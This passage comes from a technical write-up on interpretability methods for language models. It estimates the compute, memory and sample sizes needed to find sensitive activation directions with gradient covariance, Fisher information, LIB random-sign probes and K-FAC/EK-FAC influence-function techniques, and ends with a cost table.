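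FlashBoB is a kernel that computes the second derivative exactly, also in blocks. On Llama 3.2 1B with 4,096 tokens, it cut the time for a complete second-order step from 653 to 247 milliseconds and the memory from 152.5 to 39.8 GiB. Long texts can still require a lot of memory because of the rest of the model. A complete step on GPT-2 small with four texts of 32,768 tokens needed about 125 GiB, although the kernel needed less than 7 GiB for one attention layer with input of that size.

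Finite differences avoid the problem because they use only ordinary gradients, which the usual fused kernels support. Researchers who only want to test a few directions they have already chosen can also compute $Jv$ by forward-mode differentiation, which carries a small change through the model alongside the activations. Attention can limit forward-mode differentiation too, since the standard method runs out of memory at 30,000 tokens. *Channel Match* (2026), a paper on generating 3D shapes, describes a fused forward-mode kernel that handles that length.

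### LIB and random probes

LIB needs the Jacobian between each pair of adjacent layers. A backward pass through one layer gives the gradient of one output coordinate, so a layer with $d$ outputs needs $d$ passes. Attention increases the number of passes, because every output position depends on many input positions. For a text of 1,024 tokens, GPT-2 small would need 768 × 1,024, or about 786,000, backward passes per layer.

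Bushnaq and colleagues reduce this to 768 with random probes. For one output coordinate, let $g_s$ be the gradient of its value at position $s$ with respect to some input activation. LIB needs the sum of $g_sg_s^{\top}$ over all positions. Instead of computing each gradient separately, they give every position a random sign $\phi_s = \pm 1$ and compute $\sum_s \phi_s g_s$ in a single backward pass. On average, the cross-terms between positions cancel:

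$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_s \phi_s g_s\Big)\Big(\sum_s \phi_s g_s\Big)^{\top}\Big] = \sum_s g_s g_s^{\top}.$$

For example, if two positions have slopes 3 and 1, the squared sum is 16 when the signs match and 4 when they don't. The average is 10, which is $3^2 + 1^2$.

One set of signs per text was enough. In MLP layers, one set gives the exact answer, because an activation affects only its own position and squaring removes the sign. In attention layers, the error was small compared with the error from using a limited amount of text. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend using any extra compute on new texts instead of more signs, since each new text also gets new signs.

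They also tried random signs over the output coordinates, which could have removed the factor of $d$. The errors were large even with $d$ sets of signs, when the method no longer saves any computation. They don't explain why, but a simple case suggests a reason. Suppose a layer copies its 768 inputs unchanged, so the correct matrix is the identity. Signs over positions give exactly this matrix, but one set of signs over coordinates gives a matrix whose off-diagonal entries are all +1 or −1 instead of 0. Averaging 768 sets shrinks these entries to about 0.036, but each row has 767 of them, and the square root of the sum of their squares is about 1, as large as the correct entry on the diagonal. Averaging over many texts would reduce the noise further, but the eigenvectors would remain unreliable wherever eigenvalues are close together.

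Sampling labels to estimate the Fisher information is also a kind of random probe over outputs. The estimate for a single token is noisy too, but it takes so little compute that researchers can average over far more text.

Computing the LIB Jacobians for 512,000 tokens on GPT-2 small took about 24 hours on A100 GPUs. Our example model is 5.3 times as wide and has 94 times as many parameters. If compute time grows in proportion to the width times the number of parameters, the same computation would take about 500 times as long, or around 12,000 GPU-hours.

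A more efficient implementation could probably run much faster. At the speed assumed here, the arithmetic for the backward passes on GPT-2 small would take only about 10 minutes, so most of the 24 hours must come from something else, such as higher numerical precision, additional calculations or time when the GPU was idle. The same arithmetic for the larger model would take about 75 GPU-hours. Even then, LIB would need about 2,000 times as much GPU time as the gradient covariance.

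### How much text the directions need

Bell used 200 gradients for the larger models. In 4,096 dimensions, a covariance computed from 200 gradients assigns zero sensitivity to at least 3,896 perpendicular directions, even if the model is sensitive to them. Bell recommends treating the top directions as a description of the sample unless there are many more gradients than dimensions.

Bell used fewer gradients for the larger models because of memory. This limit is avoidable because the running total stays the same size however many gradients we add. Bell also kept only the gradient at the last token of each 32-token text. Keeping all of them would have given 6,400 gradients from the same 200 texts, although gradients from the same text are not fully independent.

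Having more gradients than dimensions is still not enough to identify individual eigenvectors. Suppose two eigenvectors have true eigenvalues $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If the gradients are independent and roughly Gaussian, a sample of $n$ of them typically rotates the two eigenvectors towards each other by an angle of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2/n}}{|\lambda_1 - \lambda_2|}$$

radians. If the eigenvalues differ by 10%, keeping the error to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) takes around 11,000 gradients. If they differ by 1%, it takes about a million. With thousands of eigenvalues, many will be closer than that, so researchers may be able to identify a group of directions reliably but not the individual directions within it.

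We need even more text for rare features. If a feature appears once per million tokens, we need 100 million tokens to see it 100 times. In our example, computing the gradient covariance on that much text would take about 7 GPU-hours. LIB would take about 15,000 GPU-hours if limited only by arithmetic, and over 2 million at the speed measured on GPT-2 small.

More text doesn't help identify the least sensitive directions if the arithmetic isn't precise enough. Bell found that the largest eigenvalue in GPT-2 Medium was 470 trillion times the smallest. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so the smallest eigenvalues are mostly rounding error, and their order means little.

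### Kronecker-factored methods on large models

Researchers already use a related method, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), on large models. It is the practical version of the two-part Hessian approximation from the degeneracy argument, with an activation factor and a gradient factor for each weight matrix. If a weight matrix writes directly to the residual stream, its gradient factor is also a sensitivity matrix for the stream at that point, so anyone who has run K-FAC on the model already has that sensitivity matrix.

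The factors take more memory than a residual-stream matrix because MLP layers are wider than the stream. Llama-3.1-8B's MLP layers are 14,336 wide, so the largest factors take 822 MB each. Storing the factors for all its MLP matrices would take about 83 GB, and computing them would more than double the arithmetic of the forward and backward passes. Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens to compute such factors for the MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B. Processing that many tokens with Llama-3.1-8B would take around 3 GPU-hours.

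Most large-scale uses have been for influence functions, which estimate how much each training text affected a model's output and require the inverse of the curvature matrix. Grosse and colleagues computed them for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), using a variant of K-FAC called EK-FAC. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) has since applied EK-FAC to models that handle images and text. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions (the eigenvectors) but replaces each estimated eigenvalue with the measured average of the squared gradient along that direction. This corrects K-FAC's tendency to underestimate the importance of rare features.

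EK-FAC does most of its computation before the first query. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (2025), computing the factors for a test model took 1.2 hours, and scoring 500 training texts against a query then took 3.6 seconds. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids computing the factors by sampling weights near the trained ones, and was about 100 times faster on the largest Pythia models it tested. But that method doesn't produce eigenvectors, so it can't replace EK-FAC for finding directions.

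Success with influence functions doesn't show that the individual eigenvectors are accurate. Before inverting the curvature, Grosse and colleagues added a tenth of the average eigenvalue to every eigenvalue in a layer. This treats directions whose eigenvalues are much smaller than the added amount almost identically, so errors in separating them hardly affect the result. Granziol and Juarev found that approximations that ignore curvature between blocks of weights, as K-FAC does, can have errors as large as the quantity they estimate. These errors are a bigger problem for counting a whole network's free parameters than for finding directions at a single layer.

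### Finding directions and interpreting them

Full bases for every layer of our example model contain 131,072 directions in total. Recording which texts give each direction a high, low or intermediate value adds little compute to a forward pass, but somebody then has to read the texts. At 10 minutes per direction, this would take about 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work. Bushnaq and colleagues inspected only a small selection of LIB's directions in GPT-2 small. A language model could read the texts instead. At 3,000 tokens of examples per direction, it would process about 400 million tokens, and its descriptions would still need testing on new text.

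Interventions take less compute. Pushing the activations both ways along every direction, with 10,000 tokens for each push, would take around 50 GPU-hours if we rerun only the later layers. Building the interaction graph takes more compute per token, because each round of the search for removable edges can take up to 4,096 forward passes through a layer. With a test set of 10,000 tokens, 15 rounds for every layer would take about 22 GPU-hours.

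Interpreting directions takes much more work than computing a gradient covariance, so it makes sense to check first that the directions are stable. Comparing the directions from two halves of the text takes almost no extra computation, and can save researchers from describing directions that would change with a new sample.

The table lists the estimated resources needed to find directions at all 32 layers using 512,000 tokens. The memory column covers only the matrices or vectors that each method adds.

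| Method | Passes over the text | Added memory per layer | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient covariance | 1 forward, 1 backward | 67 MB | 2 minutes |
| Fisher information, sampled | 1 forward, 1 backward | 67 MB | 2 minutes |
| K-FAC, MLP layers only | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2.6 GB | 5 minutes |
| Fisher information, exact, with random signs over positions | 1 forward, 4,096 backward | 67 MB | 75 hours |
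| Activation Hessian, 40 Lanczos steps | 80 forward and 80 backward for each layer | under 1 MB | 90 hours |
| LIB, arithmetic only | 1 forward, 4,096 backward | at least 134 MB | 75 hours |
| LIB, scaled from the GPT-2 small run | 1 forward, 4,096 backward | at least 134 MB | 12,000 hours |
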